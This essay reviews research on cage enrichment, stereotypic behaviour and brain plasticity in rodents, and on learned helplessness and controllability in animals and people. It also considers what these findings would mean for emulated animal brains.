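In *Effects of Cage Enrichment on Behavior, Welfare and Outcome Variability*, Bailoo, Murphy and colleagues (2018) housed 192 newly weaned female mice in groups of three in four grades of cage. Half the mice were from the inbred C57BL/6 strain and half from the more genetically varied SWISS strain.

The barren cages held bedding, food and water. The nesting cages also had nesting material, either a commercial product or three paper tissues. The enriched cages had nesting material, deeper bedding, a tunnel, a shelter and more height. In the super-enriched housing, a clear tunnel joined an ordinary cage to a large pet cage. The mice there had a platform with a ladder, a hammock, two wooden coconuts with a rope bridge between them, several shelters and tunnels, and a second supply of food and water. The researchers replaced some of these items every week.

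The researchers predicted that welfare would rise with each grade. To measure stereotypy, they filmed every cage for 24 hours towards the end of the experiment and scored each mouse in 240 intervals of 15 seconds.

Bailoo and colleagues saw virtually no stereotypy in either strain in the super-enriched housing. They found no consistent difference between the other three grades of housing, and C57BL/6 mice mouthed the bars more in the enriched cages than in any others. Super-enriched mice were often out of sight, so they might have performed stereotypies in hiding. The researchers think this is unlikely, because the cage bars stayed visible and the other stereotypies need more room than the shelters offered.

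Mice in the nesting and enriched cages spent more time in contact with their surroundings than mice in the barren cages, but their welfare was not consistently better. They may have touched things more only because their cages had less empty floor, so time in contact with an item is weak evidence that the item matters.

Results on the other measures were mixed. C57BL/6 mice from the two richest grades travelled further in a raised maze, which suggests less anxiety, but they spent no more time on its exposed arms. SWISS mice from the same two grades had lower levels of stress hormone. Housing had no consistent effect on how the mice responded to ambiguous cues. Perseveration was unrelated to housing or stereotypy, which is further evidence against a simple link between perseveration and stereotypy in mice.

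Many researchers resist enrichment because they fear it will make their data more variable, so that they need more animals to detect an effect. Bailoo and colleagues calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for measures such as body weight, hormones and behaviour in the mazes, and found no consistent relationship with the grade of cage. They did not include stereotypy or other behaviour in the home cage, so the finding does not extend to those.

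### Is there a threshold?

At first sight, these results suggest that enrichment reduces stereotypy only above some threshold of richness. If so, a laboratory could add a tunnel and a shelter to every small cage without reducing stereotypy.

The experiment cannot establish this, because the super-enriched housing differed from the enriched cages in too many ways. It had more space, more kinds of item, weekly novelty and a different schedule of bedding changes, and Bailoo and colleagues acknowledge that any of these could have made the difference. Space alone seems an unlikely explanation, because in the experiment on cage size, CD-1 mice at one site showed the most stereotypy in the largest cage. But if weekly novelty caused most of the difference, a small cage with weekly novelty might do nearly as well, and there would be no general threshold to find.

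A steady improvement could also look sudden. Each strain had only eight cages of each grade, and individual mice differed greatly in how much they stereotyped, so the researchers may have missed small benefits from the early steps.

There is some evidence that enrichment can reduce stereotypy without an attached pet cage. Hobbiesiefken and colleagues found that enriched mice stereotyped significantly less than mice with nesting material and a plastic house in cages of the same size. The enriched mice also had an extra floor in some weeks, and their items changed weekly. The experiment had only three cages of each kind, and the observer could see which kind each cage was. Bailoo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which nesting material alone reduced stereotypy, and another experiment in which adding complexity or novelty to standard cages with nesting material did not reduce it further.

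The answer also depends on the measure used. In SWISS mice, stress hormones improved one grade earlier than stereotypy did. Nesting material benefits mice even if it leaves stereotypy unchanged, because resting mice prefer 30 to 32°C, laboratories usually keep them at 20 to 26°C, and a nest helps them stay warm. A threshold for stereotypy would therefore be a poor minimum standard for welfare as a whole.

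The evidence supports a warning against minimal enrichment. A standard that requires "some enrichment" could permit the third grade of cage, where mice showed about as much stereotypic behaviour as they did on bare bedding. The same caution plausibly applies to virtual environments, though an emulated mouse might need more or less enrichment than a real one.

### Enrichment after a barren start

Bailoo's mice entered their cages at weaning, before most stereotypies develop, so the best housing prevented nearly all stereotypy. Stopping an animal that already paces is usually harder.

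Enrichment addresses some causes of stereotypy better than others. *Why and how should we use environmental enrichment to tackle stereotypic behavior?* names frustrated motivation and brain dysfunction as the main causes, with habit and coping as possible contributors. If a gerbil digs because it has nowhere to hide, a shelter may end its frustration. If the keeper misjudges what it needs and supplies a ball instead, the gerbil remains frustrated. Even a shelter may do much less for an animal whose brain has trouble stopping any action, or whose digging has become a habit.

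Other failures have simpler explanations. Animals lose interest in familiar items, and a dominant animal may keep a feeder to itself. Duncan and Pillay mention a pig-tailed macaque that seemed not to respond to enrichment. A post-mortem later showed that it had been severely ill.

Researchers often explain resistance to enrichment by "establishment", the idea that the more an animal repeats a behaviour, the harder it is to change. On this view, an old mouse may circle in a good cage out of habit, so its circling is no longer evidence about its present welfare. Tilly, Dallaire and Mason (2010) give a reason to doubt this in *Middle-aged mice with enrichment-resistant stereotypic behaviour show reduced motivation for enrichment*. They found that the mice that kept stereotyping were less motivated to reach enrichment. These mice may have continued because the new items were worth less to them,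 in which case the better cage had not solved their problem.

Either way, the remedy is to start enrichment early. Jones did this with striped mice, and it protected them even after they moved to standard cages.

### Taking enrichment away

Animals raised with enrichment can still develop stereotypic behaviour if they later lose it. In *Frustration and perseveration in stereotypic captive animals*, Latham and Mason (2010) raised CD-1 mice in enriched or standard cages and moved them all to standard cages at three months. The mice that lost their enrichment became far more stereotypic than those that had never had any.

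Latham and Mason suspected frustration, so they measured how hard the mice would work to get enrichment. The previously enriched mice worked harder, and those with more stress hormone after the move worked hardest. Among the males, the hormone response also predicted how much stereotypic behaviour they showed 30 days later. Mice from standard cages showed neither pattern.

This does not explain why Jones's striped mice were protected. Latham and Mason propose that every animal is frustrated by such a loss, but that an animal whose forebrain has developed normally can stop itself from repeatedly acting on the frustration. In their experiment, the previously enriched mice were as perseverative as the others, so enrichment had apparently not given them that ability. The idea fits both results, but Latham and Mason say their findings need replication.

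Later studies of losing enrichment have had mixed results. *Effects of temporary access to environmental enrichment* cites one experiment in which adult mice did not become more stereotypic after losing enrichment, and another in which hamsters became more pessimistic. The playpen mice in that paper had enrichment for only half an hour three times a week, so they lost it repeatedly. They stereotyped more than the controls, but they also spent more time in the exposed centre of a test arena, which may mean they were less anxious. The loss seems not to have harmed calves. Occhiuto, Vázquez-Diosdado and Thomas (2025), in *Dairy calves provided with environmental enrichment are more active*, found that calves given access to brushes were more active and playful than controls, even on days when they had no brushes.

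If an emulated mouse had to move to plainer surroundings, its keeper could restart it from a copy saved before it experienced the richer ones, which no laboratory can do with a live mouse. The copy would not remember the richer surroundings, so we can infer from the frustration account that it would not be frustrated by their loss. The plainer surroundings themselves would be no better.

These results suggest that a laboratory should not give its animals enrichment it plans to take away, unless it has checked how they respond to the loss. They are not a good argument for keeping animals in barren cages so that they have nothing to lose. Within nine days of access, almost all the playpen mice were running to get in, and a count of stereotypies in the home cage doesn't measure what those visits were worth to them.

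## How barren and enriched housing change the brain

*Enriched and Deprived Sensory Experience Induces Structural Changes and Rewires Connectivity* recounts Hebb's 1947 description of his pet rats, which lived in his house and solved problems better than caged rats. A house differs from a cage in so many ways that nobody could say which difference had caused the improvement, and a test of problem-solving cannot show whether a brain has physically changed.

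According to *Response of the Brain to Enrichment* (Diamond, 2001), Charles Darwin noted that domestic rabbits had smaller brains than wild ones and concluded that the domestic rabbits made less use of their intellect, instincts and senses. But generations of breeding could also explain the difference, so separating the effects of housing from those of heredity required keeping closely related animals in different cages.

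### The Berkeley experiments

Mark Rosenzweig, David Krech, Edward Bennett and Marian Diamond did this at the University of California, Berkeley. They took male rats from the same litter, often soon after weaning at about 25 days old. One joined a group of 10 to 12 rats in a cage 70 cm square, with a daily selection of ladders, tunnels and swings. He also explored a maze for half an hour a day. His brother lived alone in a small cage with solid walls in a quiet room. In some experiments a third brother had standard housing, sharing a small cage with two other rats and nothing to explore. All of them had unlimited food and water.

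*Chemical and anatomical plasticity of brain* (Bennett, Diamond and Krech, 1964) reported that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, grew heavier and thicker in the enriched rats than in their isolated brothers. At the time, most scientists thought experience could not alter the brain's structure.

Enriched and isolated rats showed small but consistent differences in the cortex. Diamond, Rosenzweig and colleagues (1972), in *Effects of Environmental Enrichment and Impoverishment on Rat Cerebral Cortex*, compared rats kept in enriched housing or in isolation for 30 days from the age of 25 days. The occipital cortex, the region at the back that handles vision, was 10.4 per cent heavier and 4.6 per cent thicker in the enriched rats. The region that handles touch was 4.7 per cent heavier and 2.2 per cent thicker. Across 13 such experiments, the enriched rat had a heavier occipital cortex than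 its isolated brother in 116 of 135 pairs. The anatomists measured the slices without knowing which cage each brain came from.

Differences in cortical thickness were often smaller after 80 days than after 30. Diamond suggests that the cage may have become monotonous. Krech, Rosenzweig and Bennett (1962), in *Effects of Complex Environment and Blindness on Rat Brain*, found that enrichment also increased the weight of the cortex in blinded rats, so the effect did not depend on sight.

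### Branches, synapses and new cells

Diamond attributes the thickening of the cortex to larger cell bodies, longer and more numerous dendrites (the branches on which a neuron receives signals), and more spines, the tiny outgrowths on dendrites where many synapses sit. Extra neurons account for little of the thickening, because the total amount of DNA in the cortex, and therefore the number of cells, stays about the same.

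At this scale the effects can be much larger than a few per cent. Ashokan, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *Complex housing causes a robust increase in dendritic complexity and spine density*, moved adult male rats from standard cages, where they lived in pairs, to a tall cage for four with climbing nets, tunnels and nesting material. After three weeks, neurons in the prelimbic cortex, a frontal region involved in flexible behaviour, had over 45 per cent more total dendrite length and over 40 per cent more spines per unit of length than those of rats that had stayed in pairs. Each group had only four to eight rats, but the measurements from the two groups hardly overlapped.

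Other regions respond differently. In the neighbouring infralimbic cortex, spine density rose but total dendrite length did not rise significantly. Ashokan and colleagues cite experiments in which months of enrichment left dendrites unchanged in the motor cortex of mice and in the cingulate cortex. In the basolateral amygdala, which is involved in fear, three weeks of similar housing made dendrites shrink.

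The hippocampus, which supports memory and navigation, changes in another way, because part of it continues to produce neurons in adulthood. Khalil (2024), in *Environmental enrichment*, reviews experiments in which mice had large cages with tunnels, toys and a running wheel. Mice that entered these cages at three weeks old had 15 per cent more neurons in the relevant layer of the hippocampus after 40 days than mice in standard cages. Six-month-old mice had 648 new neurons, compared with 285 in standard housing. Eighteen-month-old mice had far fewer, but enrichment roughly tripled the number, from 32 to 105.

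Researchers have also looked for changes in gene activity. *Systematic Review and Transcriptomic Meta-analysis of Environmental Enrichment Reveal Core Molecular Programs* (Kurowska, Miozzo and colleagues, 2026) combined 20 studies that had sequenced RNA, the molecule cells copy from active genes, and compared 13 older studies that had used gene chips. Individually, the studies had mostly implicated different genes. When the team reanalysed the raw data from mice together, hundreds to thousands of genes differed in activity between enriched and standard housing, depending on the statistical method. Enrichment increased the activity of more genes than it decreased.

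Many of these genes affect synapses. The most sensitive method detected 188 synaptic genes that became more active and 120 that became less active, so the change looks like remodelling as well as growth. Enrichment also increased the activity of genes that neurons switch on soon after they fire. This is good evidence that enriched housing makes neurons fire more, but it doesn't establish that these genes cause the structural changes. The results for rats hardly overlapped with those for mice, probably because there were only six rat studies and five of them also involved cocaine, lead or a model of brain disease.

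### Company, objects, space and running

An enriched cage usually offers more companions, objects and room than a standard one, and often a wheel. Rosenzweig, Bennett and colleagues (1977), in *Social Grouping Cannot Account for Cerebral or Behavioral Effects of Enriched Environments*, separated some of these differences by housing groups of about a dozen rats in cages of the same size with different contents. In two of the cages, the rats had to solve a maze to get from the food to the water. The table compares the rats' cortex weights with those of brothers living alone.

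| Contents of the large cage | Difference in cortex weight |
|---|---|
| Other rats only | +2.7% |
| Other rats and a maze that stayed the same | +4.1% |
| Other rats and a maze that changed daily | +5.2% |
| Other rats and changing objects | +5.5% |

Rats housed with company in a larger cage showed about half the effect of the full enriched condition. But company isn't necessary, since rats that trained alone in the mazes also developed heavier cortices. Diamond reports that a single rat in the enriched cage showed no significant change, but other Berkeley experiments found changes in single rats when researchers put them in the enriched cage in the dark or gave them a stimulant. Perhaps company matters partly because it gets rats to explore.

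In one comparison that did not fit the pattern, 48 rats shared three linked cages, and objects made no difference to their brains. Rosenzweig and colleagues suspect that the tunnels between the cages, which the rats had to climb up to, already served as a maze.

Extra space alone seems to do little. Henderson (1970), in *Brain weight increases resulting from environmental enrichment*, raised mice in small bare cages, large bare cages or large cages with things to climb, gnaw and hide in. Only the large furnished cage increased brain weight, although the large bare cage also had almost five times the floor area of the small one. Henderson did not test a small furnished cage, so the objects may need some space to have this effect.

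Running is harder to dismiss as an explanation, at least in the hippocampus. *Influence of environmental enrichment on rodents’ brains* (Domínguez-Oliva, Hernández-Avalos and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which mice lived alone with or without a wheel for 45 days. Young mice had 2,355 labelled new cells with a wheel and 613 without, and old mice had 656 and 117. Since many enriched cages contain wheels, running could account for much of the neurogenesis that researchers credit to enrichment.

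In *Enlarged housing space and increased spatial complexity enhance hippocampal neurogenesis*, Funabashi, Tsuchida and colleagues (2023) tested enriched housing without a running wheel. They implanted activity meters in mice and moved eight of them, in groups of four, to progressively larger cages. The mice then spent three weeks in the largest cage, with a second floor, tunnels and shelters that the researchers changed twice a week. Four other mice stayed in standard housing.

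The enriched mice were more active than the others only on their first day with the objects, but by the end they had significantly more tissue from immature neurons in the hippocampus. The number of dividing cells had not increased, which suggests that the housing helped new cells survive or mature instead of producing more of them.

The experiment was very small, and the four standard mice apparently shared one cage, so anything peculiar to that cage could have affected the result. The young neurons overlapped too much to count individually, so the researchers counted how often their dendrites crossed a line. Longer dendrites could raise that count without any extra neurons. Still, the result is compatible with the evidence from running wheels, since running seems to strongly affect hippocampal neurogenesis and complex surroundings may have a separate effect. The Berkeley team had ruled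 out extra movement as the cause of the changes in cortical weight, so what explains one effect of enrichment may not explain the others.

### Rats that could only watch

If the cortex responds to stimulation alone, an animal might benefit from just having something to look at. Ferchmin, Bennett and Rosenzweig (1973), in *Direct Contact with Enriched Environment Is Required to Alter Cerebral Weights*, tested this by placing rats in small mesh cages inside the enriched ones. These "observers" could see, hear and smell everything around them but could not reach the objects.

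The researchers set up four enriched cages, each holding 12 free rats and three observer cages. Four times a day they moved each observer to a different enriched cage and a different position: hanging from the ceiling, hooked to the left or right wall, or on the floor. The moves woke the observers and made them explore. When an observer arrived, the free rats often swarmed over the mesh and touched noses with it, but they soon lost interest.

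Each observer had one brother among the free rats and another living alone in a separate room. The team ran the experiment once with rats about 25 days old at the start and once with rats about 65 days old, and measured their brains after 31 days. Across 22 litters, the cortex of the free rats was 4.2 per cent heavier than that of the isolated rats. The observers' cortex was only 0.5 per cent heavier than that of the isolated rats, a difference that was not statistically significant, even though the observers had lived for a month in the middle of an enriched environment.

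The observers also behaved much like the isolated rats. In the second run, each rat spent five minutes in a cross-shaped box with four side compartments. On the first day, the free rats entered these compartments significantly more often than either the isolated rats or the observers. If anything, the observers explored slightly less than the isolated rats.

Ferchmin and colleagues concluded that a rat has to interact with varied objects to develop the changes. The same laboratory had shown rats slides for two hours, twice a day, for 30 days, with no effect on brain weight. Ferchmin and colleagues also cited earlier work by the psychologist Richard Held, who found that animals need feedback from their own movements to learn to coordinate sight and action. An observer rat could turn its head but do little to change what it saw.

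The observer cages had about 40 per cent less floor than the isolation cages, so tighter confinement might have cancelled out a small benefit from watching. Brain weight is a crude measure. Two experiments from 1952 kept rats in similar mesh cages and tested them in mazes. The caged rats did almost as well as free rats in one experiment but clearly worse in the other. Rats may learn something by watching that does not measurably change brain weight. Still, the observer-cage experiment makes it very unlikely that sights, sounds and smells alone produce the usual increase in cortex.

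### Does a bigger brain mean a better life?

There is some evidence that a thicker cortex or more new neurons indicate that an animal is better off, though neither proves it. Ashokan and colleagues cite experiments in which repeated restraint, which is stressful, shortened dendrites in the rat's medial prefrontal cortex by about 20 per cent and removed about 16 per cent of the spines. Complex housing had the opposite effect on the prelimbic part of that region. Domínguez-Oliva and colleagues also report that restraint raised stress hormone levels by about 150 per cent in rats from enriched housing and by about 250 per cent in rats that had lived alone.

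But brain measures often don't match welfare measures. In *Enriched Environment Induces Sex-Specific Changes in the Adult Neurogenesis*, Vinogradova, Sysova and colleagues (2023) kept male and female rats in large three-tiered cages or in standard ones for two months. Enrichment increased the number of immature neurons in the hippocampus only in females. The enriched females also spent less time than standard females on the exposed arms of a raised maze, a sign of anxiety. Enriched males had no more immature neurons than standard males and were no more anxious, but they learned to find an escape box faster. Anyone who judged welfare by neurogenesis would have concluded that the housing helped only the females.

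Khalil describes an experiment in which mice that spent every second day alone had more surviving new cells in the hippocampus than mice that were always in a group. This is poor evidence that a social animal enjoys being alone. In the amygdala, enrichment shrinks dendrites, and less tissue there could mean less fear.

A heavier cortex does not guarantee better learning either. Rosenzweig and colleagues kept some rats in an outdoor pit with earth, branches and weeds. These rats had heavier cortices than rats in the enriched cages but did no better in one of the team's standard mazes.

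Brain changes are therefore good evidence that housing affects an animal physically, but poor evidence of whether it feels better. Welfare scientists still have to find out what the animal chooses, how hard it will work to get it, and how it copes with stress. A brain change can still matter for welfare if it leaves the animal less able to control its behaviour, as some researchers believe changes in the basal ganglia do in stereotypic animals.

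### Enrichment or the repair of deprivation?

In most of these experiments, housing was "enriched" relative to a bare cage, where the animal often lived alone, rather than relative to normal conditions. Domínguez-Oliva and colleagues consider most of the control housing in their review barren, and warn that comparisons with isolated animals may exaggerate the benefits of enrichment. Ashokan and colleagues use the term "complex housing" instead, since such cages may only restore part of a rodent's usual way of life.

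The third brother in the Berkeley experiments lived in a standard cage, so the effects of isolation and enrichment can be measured separately. Diamond and colleagues found that when the rats were young, isolation accounted for at least as much of the difference between isolated and enriched rats as enrichment did. In rats that started at 60 days old, enrichment contributed more than isolation in the occipital cortex. The sides of the cortex, which include the region for hearing, mainly showed an effect of isolation at both ages, possibly because the isolation room was so quiet.

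The baseline here is still the standard cage, which had no objects in it. The outdoor pit is a better baseline. The cortex of rats in the pit was 7.4 per cent heavier than that of their isolated brothers, compared with 4.2 per cent for rats in enriched cages in the main laboratory and 2.0 per cent for rats in enriched cages in a shed near the pit. The pit had no toys, but it had about 80 square metres of ground for 12 rats, so it differed from the cages in space as well as richness. The result still suggests that the "enriched" cage was itself somewhat deprived.

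On this evidence, most of what researchers call enrichment effects are probably better described as partial repair of deprivation. If so, a housing standard should treat a bare cage as harming a rat by stunting its brain, rather than as only withholding a benefit. The standard also can't assume that adding more stimulation will keep enlarging the brain, because no experiment here shows gains beyond what a rat would develop in the wild.

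### What could carry over to an emulation

Applying these findings to an emulation is an inference. The structural changes described above are all forms of plasticity, and a connectome contains no rules for growing dendritic spines or adding neurons. An emulation can therefore change in these ways only if its programmers include such rules.

Suppose first that the emulation's connections never change, much like those of Eon's fly. Its virtual housing could not alter its brain, but the original animal's housing would matter a great deal. If researchers scanned a mouse that had grown up alone in a bare cage, the emulation would always have that mouse's sparse dendrites, and no virtual enrichment could repair them. For this kind of emulation, enriching the original mouse's cage would make more sense.

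If a snapshot has a mind, it might still fare well or badly from moment to moment. Its neurons would respond to cold, the smell of a predator or the feel of a nest, and some of those responses might be pleasant or unpleasant. But it could not accumulate harms or benefits that depend on lasting changes in the brain, so it would not become less capable after a long stay in a bare environment or more skilled with practice.

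Next, suppose the existing synapses can strengthen and weaken but nothing can grow. The emulated mouse could learn a maze, form a habit or become used to an object, so its past as well as its present surroundings could help or harm it. It might even get much of the functional benefit of enrichment without a thicker cortex. Rosenzweig and colleagues argued that much, if not all, of the difference between enriched and isolated rats reflected learning. If they were right, an emulation could perhaps store the same learning by changing the numbers that represent synaptic strength, without the new tissue a rat needs.

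But connections that the original mouse had lost to deprivation would not grow back. The emulation might also lack the benefits of new neurons if it could not grow them. Khalil reports evidence that new neurons help the hippocampus to tell similar experiences apart and to fit new information into familiar settings. Without them, a long-running emulation might find it harder to tell one day from another, though nobody knows how large the effect would be. The mouse might still want to run on a virtual wheel, but running would not increase neurogenesis.

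An emulation could show the whole range of housing's effects only if it modelled full structural change, with dendrites that lengthen and shrink differently in different regions and a hippocampus that gains and loses neurons. A barren environment could then stunt its brain much as a bare cage stunts a rat's, and a better one could partly repair the damage. To the extent that exercise affects the brain through substances in the blood, reproducing the effects of running would also require a simulated body with the right chemistry.

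The observer experiment is a further reason not to rely on scenery that the animal cannot affect, in any emulation that can learn or grow. A virtual mouse that could only look at a detailed meadow would be much like a rat in a mesh cage.

An emulation might also grow a thicker cortex in enriched housing only because its programmers adjusted it to do so. They need a source for the rules of growth, and experiments on caged rodents are an obvious one. If they adjust the rules until enriched housing thickens the virtual cortex by 5 per cent, the thickening shows only that they made the adjustment properly. To learn whether the emulation responds to housing as a real mouse does, they would have to test it in housing they had not used to set the rules and compare it with real mice in the same conditions.

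## Learned helplessness and the meaning of control

The observer rats at Berkeley had little control over their surroundings, but they also lacked full contact with objects and other rats, so nobody can tell from that experiment how much the lack of control mattered by itself. Other psychologists had already found a way to isolate the effect of control by giving dogs electric shocks. Their work led to the idea of learned helplessness, the passivity and heightened fear that follow uncontrollable aversive events but not identical controllable ones. People now often use the term to explain what captivity does to animals, which goes well beyond what the experiments showed.

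### Three groups of dogs

Learned helplessness was discovered by accident. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, recount that two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania had exposed dogs to 64 pairings of a tone and a shock. The students later put the dogs in a shuttle box, where a dog can end a shock by jumping a barrier between two compartments. Untrained dogs learn this easily, but most of these dogs never did.

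Overmier and Seligman (1967), in *Effects of Inescapable Shock Upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, ruled out two simple explanations for the dogs' failure to escape. The dogs had not just got used to shock, because stronger shocks in the shuttle box did not make them escape. They also had not learned some movement that later interfered with jumping, because dogs paralysed with curare during the first shocks also failed to escape.

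The cause could still have been the shocks themselves or the dogs' inability to stop them. To separate the two, *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (Seligman and Maier, 1967) compared three groups of eight dogs.

Each dog in the "escape" group received 64 shocks to the hind feet, about 90 seconds apart, while strapped into a hammock with a panel on either side of its head. Pressing a panel ended the shock, which otherwise lasted 30 seconds. The dogs learned to press once, soon after each shock began.

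The "yoked" dogs lay in the same hammock and received the same number of shocks, but pressing the panels had no effect. Each shock lasted as long as the corresponding shock had lasted on average in the escape group. After about 30 shocks, these dogs typically stopped pressing. A third group received no shocks in the hammock.

A day later, the dogs that had been in the hammock and the dogs in the third group each had ten trials in the shuttle box. In each trial, the lights dimmed, and a shock began ten seconds later unless the dog had already jumped. The trial ended when the dog jumped, or after 60 seconds.

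| Group | Average failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed 9 or 10 times | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapable shock | 2.63 | 0 of 8 | 27 seconds |
| Yoked, inescapable shock | 7.25 | 6 of 8 | 48 seconds |
| No earlier shock | 2.25 | 1 of 8 | 26 seconds |

Dogs that had been able to stop the shocks did about as well as dogs that had never been shocked. Seligman and Maier had dropped two dogs from the escape group for not learning to press the panel, which may have made that group's results look slightly better. But even if both dogs had failed all ten trials, the group's average would have risen only to about 4.1 failed trials.

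In a second experiment, nine dogs first had ten trials in the shuttle box, where they could escape the shocks. The next day they received inescapable shocks in the hammock, and the day after that they still escaped well. Dogs without the first day's experience did much worse. Another nine dogs, which had uncontrollable shocks in the shuttle box on the first day, also did badly. This showed that control, rather than familiarity with the box, had protected the first group. Seligman and Maier called this protection "immunization". The immunized dogs also pressed the useless panels more often than dogs new to shock.

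Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, report that of about 150 dogs given inescapable shock between 1965 and 1969, two thirds later failed to learn to escape and the rest seemed completely normal. The helpless dogs were physically able to jump, since a dog that had sat through repeated shocks would often leap the barrier to leave if somebody opened a door on the far side at the end of a session. Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968), in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, report that helpless dogs recovered after the experimenters repeatedly made them perform the response that ended the shock.

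### Measuring control

An animal has control over an outcome if acting changes how likely the outcome is. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, define *contingency* as the difference between two probabilities:

Contingency = P(outcome given the act) − P(outcome without the act)

Suppose a mouse has a lever, and a seed may drop into its cage in the next ten seconds. The last column of the table gives the overall chance that a seed drops if the mouse presses the lever half the time.

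| Arrangement | Chance if it presses | Chance if it doesn't | Contingency | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever usually works | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Lever does nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lever helps a little | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Lever usually prevents seeds | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| No seeds at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A mouse that presses half the time gets the same number of seeds from either of the first two levers, but only the first mouse can get more by pressing more. The fourth mouse also has control, since it can get more seeds by leaving the lever alone. For Maier and Seligman, an outcome is uncontrollable when, for everything the animal can do, the outcome is equally likely whether or not the animal does it.

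The second and third levers show why the animal has to track both probabilities. Half of the presses on each lever bring a seed, so a mouse that noticed only what followed a press could not tell the useless lever from the helpful one. Many psychologists in the 1960s thought that animals learned only from what followed their actions. Seligman and Maier's argument required that animals also notice what happens when they do nothing.

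A mouse with control of the first lever will probably press it all the time and end up with more seeds than a mouse without control. If the mouse with control then seems better off, the extra seeds could be the reason. The yoked group is necessary because yoking gives both animals the same events, so that only control differs.

Contingency does not measure how much an outcome matters. A contingency of 0.8 over a seed is worth much less to a mouse than the same contingency over a painful shock.

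### How the theory was reversed

Seligman and Maier originally thought the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did would end the shock. On this theory, the dogs expected the same in the shuttle box, so they tried less and had trouble learning from a jump that did work. Controllable shock was harmless because the dogs did not learn from it that their actions were useless. The theory also predicted that uncontrollable food would make animals worse at learning to work for food.

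The theory of learned helplessness had trouble explaining why the effects of inescapable shock usually wore off within days, and why they were so varied. The shock also made animals eat less, sleep badly, avoid company and become more fearful.

*Anticipating control over aversive stimuli is mediated by the medial prefrontal cortex* notes that Maier and Seligman changed their theory in 2016. Baratta and colleagues present a version in which passivity is the default response to prolonged aversive stimulation, and what an animal learns is that it has control.

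The evidence comes mainly from rats that receive shocks to the tail. One rat can end each shock by turning a wheel, and its yoked partner cannot. The proposed mechanism works as follows:

1. Shock excites neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem. These neurons release serotonin in other regions, which increases fear and inhibits escape.
2. If the rat can end the shock, a circuit that includes the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, detects the contingency between turning the wheel and relief.
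3. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex then activate inhibitory cells in the raphe nucleus, and these quieten the serotonin neurons.
4. Without control, the serotonin neurons remain active and become oversensitive for a few days, so that even mild events make them release too much serotonin.

Researchers have tested this by silencing and activating parts of the circuit. When they silenced the medial prefrontal cortex, rats learned to turn the wheel as quickly as usual but later behaved as if they had had no control. When they activated it during inescapable shock, the rats later escaped well when escape was possible. Stimulating the raphe neurons without any shock produced the behavioural effects usually seen after inescapable shock. These results are strong evidence that the circuit causes the effects, and they mean that having control protects a rat only if its brain registers that control.

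Immunization seems to work by changing the same pathway. A drug that blocked protein synthesis in the prefrontal cortex prevented it. Rats that had control over shock when they were 35 days old were still protected 56 days later. Control over shock also protected rats against the effects of defeat by another rat a week later, in a different part of the building.

Other findings are harder to reconcile with the theory. *Neuromodulation and Behavioral Flexibility in Larval Zebrafish* describes an experiment in which activity in the raphe fell as shocked fish became passive, and inhibiting its serotonin neurons slowed their swimming. *Spike firing attenuation of serotonin neurons in learned helplessness rats* reports weaker firing in helpless rats, although the theory predicts oversensitive neurons. Yamamoto, Hirakata and Toda (2026) point out in *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression* that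 the raphe contains distinct groups of neurons that affect stress-related behaviour differently, which may explain the discrepancy.

Differences in method could also explain some of the conflict. Baratta and colleagues complain that many experiments omit a group that can control the shock. In *mPFC Synaptosome Proteomics Reveals Novel Pathways and Muscarinic Receptor Changes*, for example, the mice labelled "escapable" received no shocks at all in the first phase. Any difference between them and the shocked mice could be due to the shock itself.

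If the theory is right, an emulated rat without serotonin signalling, which most current brain models leave out, might never become passive, however long it was unable to escape something aversive. Its persistence would be poor evidence that it was coping. The theory also implies that an emulation with a badly modelled prefrontal pathway might, like the rats with a silenced prefrontal cortex, learn to turn the wheel and still get no protection from doing so.

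### What control does not change

Baratta and colleagues say the classic effect lasts two to three days. *Encore*, a review of animal models of stress, gives the same figure for mice but up to a week for rats. Seligman and Maier retested their six most affected dogs after a week, and five still failed every trial. But those dogs had already failed once in the same box, which may have prolonged the effect.

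Control also leaves many effects of shock unchanged. In male rats, stress hormones rise by the same amount whether or not the rat can end the shock. With or without control, the rats later run less in a wheel and show less preference for sugar water, and researchers commonly treat the weaker preference as a sign of reduced pleasure. So controllable shock is still bad for a rat, and giving an animal a way to switch off a harm would not be enough to make a harmful environment acceptable.

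Most of the work on the circuit used male rats. When researchers tested females, control did not protect them. The females learned to turn the wheel as well as the males but relied on a different circuit, which stores habits and does not track contingency. When the researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex, the females used the same circuit as the males, and control protected them.

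*Coping with stress produces differential systemic and brain corticosterone patterns* reports that female rats, unlike males, had higher levels of the stress hormone corticosterone after uncontrollable shock than after controllable shock. Control therefore affected the females' hormones at the time but apparently not their later behaviour, and the reverse was true of the males. Measuring only hormones or only behaviour would suggest that control matters to only one sex.

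### Evidence from people

Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, repeated the three-group design on people, using an unpleasant tone instead of shock. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) then ran four experiments in which students first faced either inescapable noise or unsolvable problems, and later tried either to escape noise or to solve anagrams. Each experience impaired performance on both tasks. Helplessness therefore doesn't require pain, at least in people, though repeatedly failing at a problem is presumably unpleasant.

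More recent experiments have measured brain responses. In *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas*, Limbachia, Morrow and colleagues (2021) showed people two circles drifting around a screen. When the circles touched, they received a mild shock and heard a loud buzzer. Half the participants could end both by repeatedly pressing a button to turn a virtual wheel. Each of the others was yoked to one of these participants and received shocks of the same length, whatever they pressed.

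People with control had weaker responses in two regions involved in anxiety, the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis and the anterior insula. Their skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal, was no different. Earlier studies had mixed results, and some found little or no reduction in the brain's response to pain.

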